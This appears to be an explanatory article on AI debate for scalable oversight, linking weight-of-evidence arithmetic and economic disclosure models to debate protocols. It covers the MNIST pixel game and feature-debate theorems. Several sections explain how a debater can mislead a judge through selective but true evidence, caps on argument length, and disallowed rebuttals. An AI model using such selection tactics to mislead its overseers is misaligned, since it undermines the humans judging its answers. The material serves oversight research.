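# Debate with independent evidence: protocols in which a judge adds up separate pros and cons

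## Debate before a judge, and what makes evidence independent

AI debate is a proposed way of training and checking AI systems whose answers are too hard for people to assess directly. Two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question. A judge who could not have settled the question alone picks a winner, and the verdict determines both systems' rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists it among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

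Some debate formats require each argument to count as a separate piece of evidence, so that the judge can add up the pros and subtract the cons. Whether this gives the right answer depends on conditional independence, a concept from probability theory, and on a couple of further assumptions that often go unnoticed.

### The 2018 proposal

In a debate, two debaters see a question and each chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's. Neither is assigned a wrong answer to defend. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Rewards are zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to let the other's false claim pass. The debate mostly serves to produce a training signal, and after training, a system can give its opening answer without a debate.

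Irving and colleagues rest the whole scheme on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind.

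Alice and Bob follow one line of objection and reply instead of listing everything relevant, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through has conceded. The full reason for the right answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees a single path through it. That path is informative because each debater had every incentive to pick the strongest move at each turn. This format suits the judge described in OpenAI's plain-language announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), who can reason about a few arguments at a time but cannot sift through all of them.

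A result from complexity theory gave debate much of its early appeal. Suppose the judge can only run computations whose length grows moderately with the size of the question. This judge can handle problems in the class NP by checking a single proposed solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result and argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

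Evidence on actual judges is mixed. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop is weak evidence of harm because it falls slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .068).

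Following one line of argument works when one line can decide the matter, but for many questions the case for an answer may consist of many weak considerations, none decisive. To handle this, Irving and colleagues propose that one debater state a summary of all the evidence and the other challenge any part of it, narrowing the dispute until it concerns a single consideration. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but that it is unclear whether it works in general.

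Their example of counting primes shows why addition helps. Alice claims a count of all the primes below some enormous number and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until one number is left, which the judge tests. Until then, the judge only adds and subtracts. The same method would reduce a thousand pros and cons to one disputed item in about ten halvings, provided that their total weight is the sum of their individual weights.

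The 2018 rules for ordinary debate also create a practical problem, because a debater wins by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's points. This is unfair to a case built from weak evidence, since each point is easy to belittle. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how much confidence each point deserves, in effect putting a number on it. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated it.

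### Pros and cons as arithmetic

People put numbers on arguments long before this. In September 1772 Benjamin Franklin wrote to the chemist Joseph Priestley, who had asked his advice about a job offer. Franklin explained how he made hard decisions, without telling Priestley what to choose. He drew a line down a sheet of paper, headed the columns Pro and Con, and wrote down considerations as they occurred to him over several days. Then he estimated their weights. Where a pro and a con seemed equal he struck out both, and where one pro seemed equal to two cons he struck out all three. The considerations that remained showed him which side was stronger. He called the method moral or prudential algebra, and admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with algebraic precision.

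The letter doesn't explain what the weights measure, or why it is legitimate to cancel one reason against another of a different kind. The statistician I. J. Good spent much of his career on an answer. In 1941 he was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in the British work on German naval ciphers, where codebreakers had to combine many faint clues about whether a guess was right. *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good, 1979) recounts that Turing scored each clue by a logarithm, without knowing that the philosopher Charles Peirce had used the same quantity in 1878 under the name "weight of evidence".

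The definitions take only a few lines. Let H be a claim and E a piece of evidence, and write P(E | H) for the probability of E given that H is true. The odds of H are the probability of H divided by the probability of its denial:

O(H) = P(H) / P(not-H)

Bayes' rule gives the probability of H after learning E as P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The same formula holds for not-H. Dividing the one by the other removes P(E) and leaves

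O(H | E) = O(H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The final fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Good's more general name for it is the Bayes factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the log-odds of H after the evidence equal the log-odds before it plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. That logarithm is the evidence weight, written W(H : E). It is positive for a pro, negative for a con, and zero for evidence that is equally probable whether H is true or false.

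Turing measured evidence in bans, where one ban is a factor of ten in the odds, and for everyday use in decibans, or tenths of a ban. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* measures the same quantity in powers of two, so a likelihood ratio of 2:1 adds one bit, about three decibans.

| Probability of the claim | Odds | Log-odds in decibans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −9.5 |
| 33.3% | 1 to 2 | −3.0 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
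| 66.7% | 2 to 1 | +3.0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +9.5 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +20.0 |

With two pieces of evidence, the probability of both given H is P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H and E₁), and likewise for not-H. Dividing and taking logarithms as before gives the rule that Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, states for the general case:

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁)

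This holds without assuming independence. Weights always add if the judge computes each one given everything already counted. But the last term, the weight of the second argument, may depend on the first argument, so a judge facing twenty arguments would have to weigh each new one in light of all the earlier ones.

Conditional independence removes that burden. Two pieces of evidence are conditionally independent if, once the truth of H is fixed, learning one doesn't change the probability of the other: P(E₂ | H and E₁) = P(E₂ | H), and the same for not-H. The last term then becomes W(H : E₂). Under this condition, each argument has a single weight, whatever else the judge has heard and in whatever order, so Franklin may cross out pros and cons that balance.

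Good's 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*, illustrates this with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, so it weighs 3 decibans in favour of "loaded". Any other face has a likelihood ratio of (2/3)/(5/6) = 4/5, or about 1 deciban against. The throws are independent given whether the die is fair or loaded, so their weights add. Three throws without a six therefore almost exactly cancel one six, and Franklin's method would allow all four to be struck out.

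Turing also noticed that the expected weight of evidence in favour of a true claim is never negative, so on average evidence favours the truth. But when weights follow a bell curve, their standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of their average. If the evidence on some question is expected to favour the truth by 10 decibans, the standard deviation is about 9, and the total will point the wrong way roughly one time in seven. Good called this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". It means that an honest debater with perfect access to the evidence can still have more evidence against them than for them.

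### Two witnesses who agree

Good evidence is usually conditionally independent without being independent in the plain sense of having nothing to do with other evidence.

Suppose a traffic light was either red or green, with even odds, and two witnesses saw it from different corners. Each reports the colour correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes have no common cause. Before either speaks, the chance that the second witness will say "red" is 50%. Once the first has said "red", it rises to 82%. The two agree 82% of the time, but would agree only half the time if their reports were independent. The reports are strongly dependent because both track the colour of the same light.

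Now suppose the light was red. The second witness says "red" with probability 90%, whatever the first one said. The two reports are now independent, because the colour of the light was the only source of dependence between them. Each report of "red" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, which is 9.5 decibans. Two of them add up to 19 decibans, or odds of 81 to 1, so the probability of red is 98.8%.

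If the second witness had merely repeated what the first one said, the testimony would sound the same, but the repetition would have zero weight. Red would still be 90% likely, and a judge who added two weights of 9.5 would overstate the odds by a factor of nine. Good gives a courtroom example in which jurors shouldn't hold it against the accused that he is in the dock, because the evidence that put him there will come up again in the trial.

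The reverse mismatch also occurs, for example when two fair coins are tossed and the claim is that they landed the same way up. The coins are independent in the plain sense, and either one alone has no bearing on the claim, so each has weight zero. Seeing both settles the claim, but the separate weights still add up to zero. Adding them fails because, once the claim is known to be true, the result of one coin determines the other.

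### Three assumptions that are easy to run together

The claim that the judge can add up independent pros and cons contains at least three assumptions, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Whether pieces of evidence are conditionally independent depends on the claim and the evidence, not on anyone's skill. Good gives motive, opportunity and ability in a criminal trial as rough examples. Kovařík and Carey (2019) brought the idea into AI debate in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. They suggest that conditional independence is often a reasonable approximation when someone is choosing a car, and an especially good one for questionnaires filled in by unconnected respondents.

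The condition has to hold under the denial of the claim as well as under the claim, which is easier to overlook. Good, prompted by the statistician Herman Rubin, noted that it usually requires both to be simple hypotheses, ones that fix definite probabilities for the evidence. A denial often covers several different possibilities. Suppose that an unfair die is equally likely to be one that shows a six a third of the time or one that never shows a six. Averaged over the two, an unfair die shows a six one time in six, the same as a fair one, so a first six has weight zero. But it rules out the die that never shows a six, so a second six weighs 3 decibans in favour of "unfair". The throws are independent for any particular die, but not given only that the die is unfair. The denial of a claim like "Bali is the best place to go" covers far more than two possibilities.

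Assigning the right weights depends on the judge's competence. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, the judge knows the true probabilities and updates on them correctly, and the paper leaves judges with mistaken starting beliefs to later work. People are less reliable than the judge in this model. Good warned that different jurors may overestimate or underestimate the same item by different amounts, and he estimated that the smallest weight human judgment can detect is about one deciban. Small errors add up just as weights do, so a judge who overrates each of ten pros by one deciban, too little to notice, ends up with odds ten times too high, even if the ten pros are perfectly independent.

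The remaining assumption is that nobody with a stake in the outcome chose which evidence the judge would see. Debate violates this assumption by design, since the debaters choose the evidence and are rewarded for winning. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the judge treats the arguments as if nobody had selected them.

Suppose someone throws a fair die sixty times and gets the expected ten sixes. An advocate for "loaded" shows the judge only those ten throws. They are genuine and conditionally independent, and the judge correctly weighs each at a factor of two. Starting from even odds, the judge arrives at 1,024 to 1 that the die is loaded. An opponent who could show the other fifty throws would bring that to about 68 to 1 in favour of "fair", which is the correct reading of all sixty. But if each side may show only ten throws, the opponent's ten together multiply the odds by about one ninth,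 and the judge still ends at 110 to 1 for the false claim. The limit favours the advocate, who has a few strong items, over the opponent, who has many weak ones. Kovařík and Carey's 2019 theorem measures the judge's error in terms of evidence left unheard in this way.

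## Economic models of advocates who choose their evidence, 1980s to 2025

Economists studied judges in this position for decades before anyone proposed AI debate. In their standard model, an advocate knows the facts, wants a particular verdict, and can show or withhold evidence but cannot fake it. The advocate might be a seller with test results for a product or a prosecutor with a case file. Everything the advocate shows is true, but the selection can still mislead, as the ten genuine sixes did in the example of the die.

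The judge can respond by drawing conclusions from what the advocate left out, or by hearing a rival advocate. Early results suggested that both could work, provided the judge had time for all the evidence.

### How silence unravels

Suppose a seller's product has a quality grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller has a certificate stating the grade and may show it or withhold it. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average grade, which is 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by showing the certificate. Once those sellers do so, silence can only mean a grade from 1 to 3, so buyers who see no certificate expect a 2. Now a seller with a 3 gains by showing it, and the expectation after silence falls to 1.5. A seller with a 2 then gains by showing it too. Only sellers with a 1 are left, so buyers correctly take a missing certificate to mean a grade of 1.

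Economists call this process unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that it occurs when a seller has any number of items of data. The seller's report must be true but can be as precise or vague as the seller likes. Milgrom credits a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

Milgrom's proof covers all grades at once. The seller can always reveal everything, so whatever the data are, any other report they choose must leave the buyer expecting at least as high a quality as full disclosure would. But if the buyer understands the seller's strategy, the buyer's expectation, averaged over all the data the seller might have, is the same after the seller's reports as after full disclosure, because both averages equal what the buyer expected before hearing anything. Since the expectation after the seller's report is never lower than after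 full disclosure, and the averages are equal, the two expectations must be equal whatever the data are. The seller therefore hides nothing that matters to the purchase.

The same reasoning lets the judge in the die example reach the correct conclusion without hearing an opponent. If an advocate for "loaded" may show as many of the sixty throws as they like and shows ten sixes, a sceptical judge concludes that the other fifty were not sixes. The sixty throws together favour "fair" by 68 to 1.

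Scepticism works only if the judge knows what to be sceptical about. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify both the product data and a statement like "I have reported everything I know". A buyer who couldn't verify such a statement couldn't tell a seller who has no evidence from one who is hiding bad evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test sometimes gives no clear result. The seller announces good results and stays silent about bad ones, but buyers can't treat silence as proof of low quality because the test may have been inconclusive.

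For example, suppose the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the test is inconclusive half the time. Every seller of a bad product stays silent, and so do half the sellers of a good one, so a silent seller's product is good with probability one third. This helps sellers who know their product is bad, because full disclosure would have lowered that probability to zero. It hurts sellers whose test was inconclusive, because an honest report of that result would have left the probability at one half.

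Limited time also stops full unravelling. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to take in only some of the observations, which are conditionally independent given the product's quality. Milgrom shows that in one equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing, the seller reports as many of the most favourable observations as the buyer can take in. The buyer assumes that each unreported observation is no better than the worst one reported, and so isn't fooled, but still doesn't learn everything.

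In the die example, an advocate who can show only ten throws will show ten sixes whenever the sixty throws include at least ten. A loaded die produces that many 99.9% of the time, and a fair die about 55% of the time. A judge who allows for the selection therefore arrives at odds of about 1.8 to 1 that the die is loaded, instead of 1,024 to 1. This removes almost all the false confidence, but the judge still doesn't know the results of the other fifty throws.

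### When a rival makes up for a naive judge

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between advocates brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the judge reasons strategically and knows the relevant variables and what each party wants. If the judge doesn't reason strategically or lacks that knowledge, competition is not generally enough. But competition can reduce or even eliminate the need for strategic reasoning and prior knowledge when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or when the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, the judge needs both competing advocates and sophisticated scepticism.

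Opposed interests help when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose both sides know all the facts and can prove any of them, and the judge naively believes whatever the evidence shown so far supports. If the judge is leaning towards the wrong verdict, the side that deserves to win has a reason to show the rest of the evidence, so the judge can't settle on that verdict while that side still has something to add. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the general condition from Milgrom and Roberts, which is that whatever the truth is, some party must want it known.

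Rivalry alone doesn't guarantee this. Two dealers selling the same model of car compete for the commission, but they share an interest in not mentioning a fault that every car of that model has.

The argument also fails when the opponent doesn't have time to present all their evidence. This misled the naive judge of the die when each side could show only ten throws. A judge who allows for selection avoids that mistake, but with almost no help from the opponent. Practically any sixty throws, from either die, include ten that aren't sixes, so showing ten of them tells the judge nothing new, and the odds stay at 1.8 to 1. When both sides have more than enough evidence to fill their time, the judge learns little from the fact that they filled it.

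### Five aspects and two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked how well a judge can do under such a limit. In their model, a question has five independent and equally important aspects, each favouring one of two debaters. The judge wants to rule for the debater favoured by at least three. Both debaters know which side each aspect favours, and each wants to win regardless. A debater can raise an aspect only if it truly favours them. The judge hears only two arguments in total, and announces beforehand which arguments will win.

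Each of the five aspects favours one debater or the other, which gives 32 possible cases. In 30 of these, each debater has at least one favourable aspect to raise, so if each makes one argument, the count is tied. A judge who only counted arguments, and tossed a coin for ties, would on average give the wrong verdict in 15 of the 32 cases. A better rule has to take into account which argument a debater picks.

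Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how few wrong verdicts are possible in each format:

| Format | Rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One debater makes two arguments | Any two aspects win | 10 |
| One debater makes two arguments | Two aspects next to each other in the list win | 5 |
| One debater makes two arguments | Two aspects from 1, 2 and 3, or both 4 and 5, win | 4 (the minimum) |
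| Both make one argument at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One makes an argument and the other replies | Best possible rule | 3 |

The best rule for a single speaker is the easiest to check. A speaker with three or more aspects must have two in the same group, so they rightly win. A speaker with only two wins wrongly if both are in the same group, as in four of the ten possible pairs. The grouping can be arbitrary and still help, because a speaker with more evidence is more likely to have two aspects in the same group.

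When both debaters speak at once, the minimum of five is an average. Glazer and Rubinstein reach it with a rule under which, in ten of the cases, the debaters have to guess each other's choices and each side wins half the time.

The best format lets the second debater hear the first argument before replying. One rule that achieves three mistakes is this:

| The first debater raises aspect | The second debater wins only by replying with aspect |
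|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The first debater wins if they have some aspect and every reply listed against it, because the opponent then has no winning reply. They win undeservedly when they have only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, and lose undeservedly when they have only 1, 3 and 5. The other 29 verdicts are right.

Under this rule, aspect 3 is a winning reply to aspect 2 but not to aspect 1, although all three carry the same weight. Aspects 1 and 3 are not winning replies to each other, so whichever one the first debater raises, the second debater loses by answering with the other. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains such a pair. Five aspects form ten pairs, and a rule with only three mistakes can list at most eight winning replies, so at least two pairs have no winning reply in either direction.

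The rule works this way because the judge can also infer from a reply which replies the second debater could not make. Suppose the first debater raises aspect 1 and the second replies with aspect 3. The second debater would have won by replying with aspect 2, so the judge infers that aspect 2 favours the first debater. The first debater now has two aspects and the second has one. The first needs only one of the remaining two, which happens with probability 75%. If the second debater had replied with aspect 2, the probability that the first debater deserved to win would have been only 20%, partly because a first debater with a winning argument would have raised it instead of aspect 1.

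Although the aspects are independent, so that a judge can't infer aspect 2 from aspect 3 itself, the judge can learn a great deal about aspect 2 from a debater's choice of aspect 3 as a reply to aspect 1. A judge who gives each aspect a fixed evidence weight, regardless of the circumstances in which a debater raised it, throws this information away. Glazer and Rubinstein, in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, relate this to ordinary argument, where people often mean more than they literally say.

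They also asked students at Tel Aviv University to choose counterarguments. In one question, an opponent claims that education is not improving in most of the world's capitals and cites its decline in Bangkok. The student has equally good evidence of improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but can use only one. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent cited Amsterdam instead of Bangkok, 78% of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels. A further 58 students had to answer a report on Tuesday's television programmes with a report on either Wednesday's or Thursday's, and about 69% chose Wednesday's. The surveys were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more experiments.

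The answers fit the idea that people treat skipping the obvious reply as an admission. But they don't show that people use a good rule, because an intuitive rule for replies can produce more mistakes than allowing no replies at all. If the judge requires an argument about a Far Eastern city to be answered with another Far Eastern city, and any other argument to be answered with a city outside the Far East, the debate produces seven mistakes. Letting a single speaker win by citing two cities from the same group produces only four.

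Other models give similar results when pieces of evidence look equal. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a 1990 model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker can show only one of several equally reliable signals. The best rule puts the signals in order and treats showing one as an admission that all the earlier ones were unfavourable. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* studies debates over several issues and finds that cons affect the outcome more than pros do.

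The three remaining mistakes come from restricting what debaters may do. If the first debater can claim any three aspects, truly or falsely, and the second wins only by showing that one of those claims is false, the judge never makes a mistake. A debater who has three aspects can name them safely, while one who has fewer must include a false claim. The judge needs to check only one aspect. The summary-and-challenge format that Irving and colleagues later proposed has the same structure.

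### Rules that measure how much evidence each side has

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies this problem with AI debate in mind. It doesn't cite Glazer and Rubinstein, but its judge faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Both sides can show as many true arguments as the judge has time for, and the judge must work out which side has more arguments left to show.

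In the main example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know the whole history, and each wants a particular answer. The politician will check four examples from each. Of 40 relevant increases, one economist can cite 32 and the other 8, so both can easily find four. A rule that favours countries with seven-letter names would help the politician, even though name length has no bearing on wages, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that fit.

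The model consists of a list of possible situations, their probabilities, and the arguments available to each side in each situation. An "argument" can be a bundle, such as a set of four examples. The judge publicly commits to a rule that gives each side's probability of winning for every pair of arguments, and then both sides choose their arguments at the same time. In the cases the bounds cover, the error is the probability that the wrong side wins.

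Under their simplest rule, the judge randomly ranks all the arguments either side could make, and whoever presents the higher-ranked one wins. Each side should then play its best-ranked argument, whatever it knows about its opponent. If the deserving side has m arguments and the other has n, the wrong side holds the highest-ranked argument, and so wins, with probability n/(m + n). If the deserving side has 10,000 arguments and the other has 100, that probability is 1 in 101.

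Asking for examples in bundles makes this rule much more accurate. If each economist gave a single example, the ranking would favour the wrong one with probability 8/40, or 20%. But there are 35,960 ways to choose four examples out of 32, and only 70 ways to choose four out of 8. With bundles of four, the error rate falls below 0.2%, because a fourfold advantage in examples becomes more than a 500-fold advantage in bundles.

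In Heckett and Conitzer's model, the judge can do better still if each side knows exactly what the other could say. The judge highlights a small random selection of arguments for each side and declares that a highlighted argument beats one that isn't. For each pair of opposing highlighted arguments, the judge tosses a coin in advance to fix the winner. Suppose the wrong side has one highlighted argument available and the deserving side has ten. The deserving side needs only one that beats its opponent's, and the probability that all ten fail is 1 in 1,024. In the minimum-wage example, this method chooses the right economist at least 99.99% of the time. As m/n grows, the smallest achievable error falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in m/n.

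That speed depends on the debaters knowing each other's arguments. When each side sees only its own, Heckett and Conitzer construct cases in which no rule can bring the error below n/(2m). Extra evidence can also hurt the deserving side in this setting. In one of their examples, each side has a single move in a game like rock-paper-scissors, and the deserving side always has the move that beats the other, so a suitable rule makes no mistakes. If the deserving side instead has all three moves, it can no longer tell which one its opponent has, and every rule errs at least one time in six.

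The judge's rule also poses practical problems. In the minimum-wage example, it amounts to a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, which the economists would have to understand. The time needed to check a given rule's error grows moderately with the size of the problem's full description. But deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

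The bounds are also strongest when the deserving side has far more arguments available, and weaker when the contest is close. In Glazer and Rubinstein's five-aspect model, a random ranking would make ten mistakes on average, twice as many as their best rule for simultaneous arguments. The bounds don't account for a false answer that happens to have many superficially good arguments, in which case measuring the number of arguments precisely won't help the judge find the truth.

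### Why more advocates can mean less information

Gentzkow and Kamenica looked at an earlier stage, when advocates decide what to investigate. In their model, nobody starts with private knowledge. Each advocate chooses a study, free of charge, and the results become public whatever they are. Advocates therefore can't hide bad results, but competition between them can still reduce what people learn.

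In their opening example, two companies each make a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of all consumers buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy the better-looking drug only if it is more likely than not to be highly effective. Each company can fully test its own drug or do nothing. If neither tests, each sells to 25% of consumers. If one tests alone, its share falls to 20% on average and its rival's rises to 40%, because the test usually goes badly. If both test, each sells to 34% on average. Both would gain by testing together, but each does better by not testing, whatever the other does. So neither tests, and consumers learn nothing. A cartel would have tested both drugs and fully informed consumers.

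The outcome changes if companies can test each other's drugs. Each would expose its rival's, and full information becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a general condition for this kind of result. Whatever studies the others have run, each advocate must be able to add one that brings the combined evidence to any more informative result the group could reach together. When this holds, advocates can't reveal more by coordinating than by competing. If they could, at least one advocate would prefer the more informative outcome and could bring it about alone.

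Independent evidence can satisfy this condition if every study is a separate draw from the same source and there is no limit on the number of studies, because any advocate can then supply whatever is missing. A cap on how much evidence each advocate can supply is enough to violate it. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe a company that sells genetically modified food and a rival that doesn't, each able to fund independent safety research up to a fixed precision. The first company wants as much evidence as possible, while the rival benefits from doubt and funds none. The public gets half the precision the two could have provided together. A limit on the length of a debate is the same kind of cap.

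This comparison between competing and cooperating advocates doesn't carry over directly to AI debate. In each example, the advocates can gain something jointly, such as larger total sales. In a zero-sum debate the total reward is fixed, so there is no joint gain for competition to destroy.

Gentzkow and Kamenica show that adding advocates can't reduce the information in the least informative equilibrium, but this guarantee also requires all advocates to have access to exactly the same studies. Each must be able to duplicate another's finding, not merely produce a new one of equal quality, so the guarantee doesn't cover advocates whose evidence must be independent.

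A small extension of one of their examples shows how this can matter. Studies are independent, and an advocate who commissions any must commission at least two. Anna wants the public to see three studies, so when she is the only advocate she commissions three. Then Ben, who wants the public to see two, joins and commissions two. Anna can't add just one, and if she prefers a total of two to a total of four or more, she adds none, so the public sees two studies instead of three. If she could commission three studies of which two duplicated Ben's, she would do so, and the public would again see three different studies.

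Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when advocates take turns, one may withhold a finding they would like the public to know, because revealing it would prompt others to reveal more. Their model assumes that nobody can obscure a rival's evidence with many useless messages, which is reasonable only if the judge can process everything without effort.

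## Debates limited to single checkable facts, 2018 to 2019

In the first experiment on AI debate, as in the economists' models, advocates could select evidence but not fake it. Language models in 2018 could not yet sustain an argument, so Irving and colleagues had the debaters reveal single pixels of a picture instead of arguing. A year later, Kovařík and Carey generalised this game into a mathematical model and worked out when the true answer wins.

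### Arguing about a handwritten digit

The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture, but the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed. Before the debates, Irving and colleagues trained one version of the judge to recognise digits from four randomly chosen non-black pixels and another to recognise them from six. They didn't train the judge during the debates because that would have required the right answers, which nobody has in the situations debate is meant for.

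One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, and could choose any such pixel but could not misreport it. In the main version of the game, both debaters first named the digit they would argue for, and the debater whose digit the judge scored higher at the end won. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the true digit is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom. Bob reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and wins.

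In a harder version, the liar didn't have to name a digit and won whenever the judge's best guess among all ten digits was wrong. This table gives the percentage of pictures that the judge got right:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar not committed to a digit | Debate, both digits named first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

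The honest debater had to be able to beat all nine false digits, because the liar could use whichever worked best. The last column is therefore less inflated than it may look, even though the judge compared only two digits there and had to pick from ten when it saw random pixels. The honest debater was helped by being able to choose different pixels against each lie.

Naming the digits first accounts for much of the improvement. A liar who hasn't committed to a digit can start by suggesting a 6 and switch to an 8 if the honest debater's pixels rule out a 6. Irving and colleagues take this as support for making debaters state a claim before defending it, because the opponent then has fewer possible arguments to answer.

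Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule against revealing black pixels. The best evidence that a digit isn't an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest debater wasn't allowed to show one. So restricting which facts debaters can show may favour a false answer even when both sides show only true facts.

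The experiment provided only modest evidence about debate in general, and Irving and colleagues called it preliminary. A search program, rather than trained debaters, chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations of the game against the actual judge. The results therefore describe nearly optimal play and do not show whether AI systems would learn to play that way.

The liar in the digit game also had no choice about lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) objects that debate experiments with known answers treat lying as defending a wrong proposition, although a liar must also believe that the proposition is false. The objection applies to the digit game because the liar was a search program, which had no beliefs. The game tested whether true answers tend to win, which is also the subject of Kovařík and Carey's model.

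### The rules of feature debate

In Kovařík and Carey's model, feature debate, a world is an infinite list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. In the digit game, the features would be pixels. A yes-or-no fact is a feature that can only be 0 or 1. The answer to a question is the value of some function f of the features, also between 0 and 1. For example, the answer to "Is the picture a 5?" is 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

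The debate goes as follows:

1. Chance selects a world w. Both debaters see all of it. The judge knows only how probable each world was beforehand.
2. The debaters simultaneously choose answers a₁ and a₂ between 0 and 1.
3. A coin toss decides who argues first. The debaters then take turns, each revealing one new feature at a time, until both have made N arguments.
4. The judge works out the average value of f over all worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by their probabilities. Call this final belief b.
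5. The first debater receives |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign.

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The debate error is the distance between the winning answer and the true answer f(w).

Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters in this model never lie about a feature, because the judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater misstated a feature, the opponent could point this out, and the judge could check it and penalise the liar. A debater who expects this has no reason to lie, so the analysis loses nothing by leaving lies out. This reasoning holds only if the judge can check whichever feature is in dispute. Irving and colleagues observe that two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

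The judge calculates perfectly but ignores that the debaters selected the features, and learns nothing from the answers themselves. These assumptions make the model much easier to solve, but some of the failures described below would disappear with a sceptical judge.

### Which answers are optimal

Once the debaters have given different answers, the one with the higher answer never loses by pushing the judge's belief up, and the other never loses by pushing it down. How far each can push it depends on who speaks last, because the last speaker can respond to everything the other has revealed.

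Let L be the final belief if both play perfectly and the debater pushing down speaks last. Let H be the final belief if the debater pushing up speaks last. In symbols, with b depending on all the revealed features,

L = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of b

where i₁ is the first feature revealed, i₂ the second, and so on, and n stands for N. H is the same expression with "max" and "min" exchanged. L is never greater than H.

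Kovařík and Carey prove in Lemma 8 that the optimal answers are exactly those from L to H. The coin toss in step 3 makes the final belief L half the time and H half the time, whichever debater gave the higher answer. A debater therefore does best by minimizing its answer's average distance from L and H. That average is half the gap between L and H for every answer in the range, and larger for any answer outside it.

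Suppose L is 40% and H is 70%. An answer of 60% is on average 15 points from the judge's final belief, and an answer of 90% is on average 35 points away. The debater who answers 60% therefore gains 20 points on average, whether the truth is 60%, 90% or 5%. The truth affects the outcome only through the features that the debaters can reveal in the time available, so the worst possible debate error is the greater of the distances from the true answer to L and to H.

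### How many arguments are enough

Kovařík and Carey show in Proposition 9 that if a question depends on at most N features, N arguments per side are enough for the truth to win. Either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone, and the opponent can't prevent it. So L and H both equal the true answer, which by Lemma 8 is the only optimal answer.

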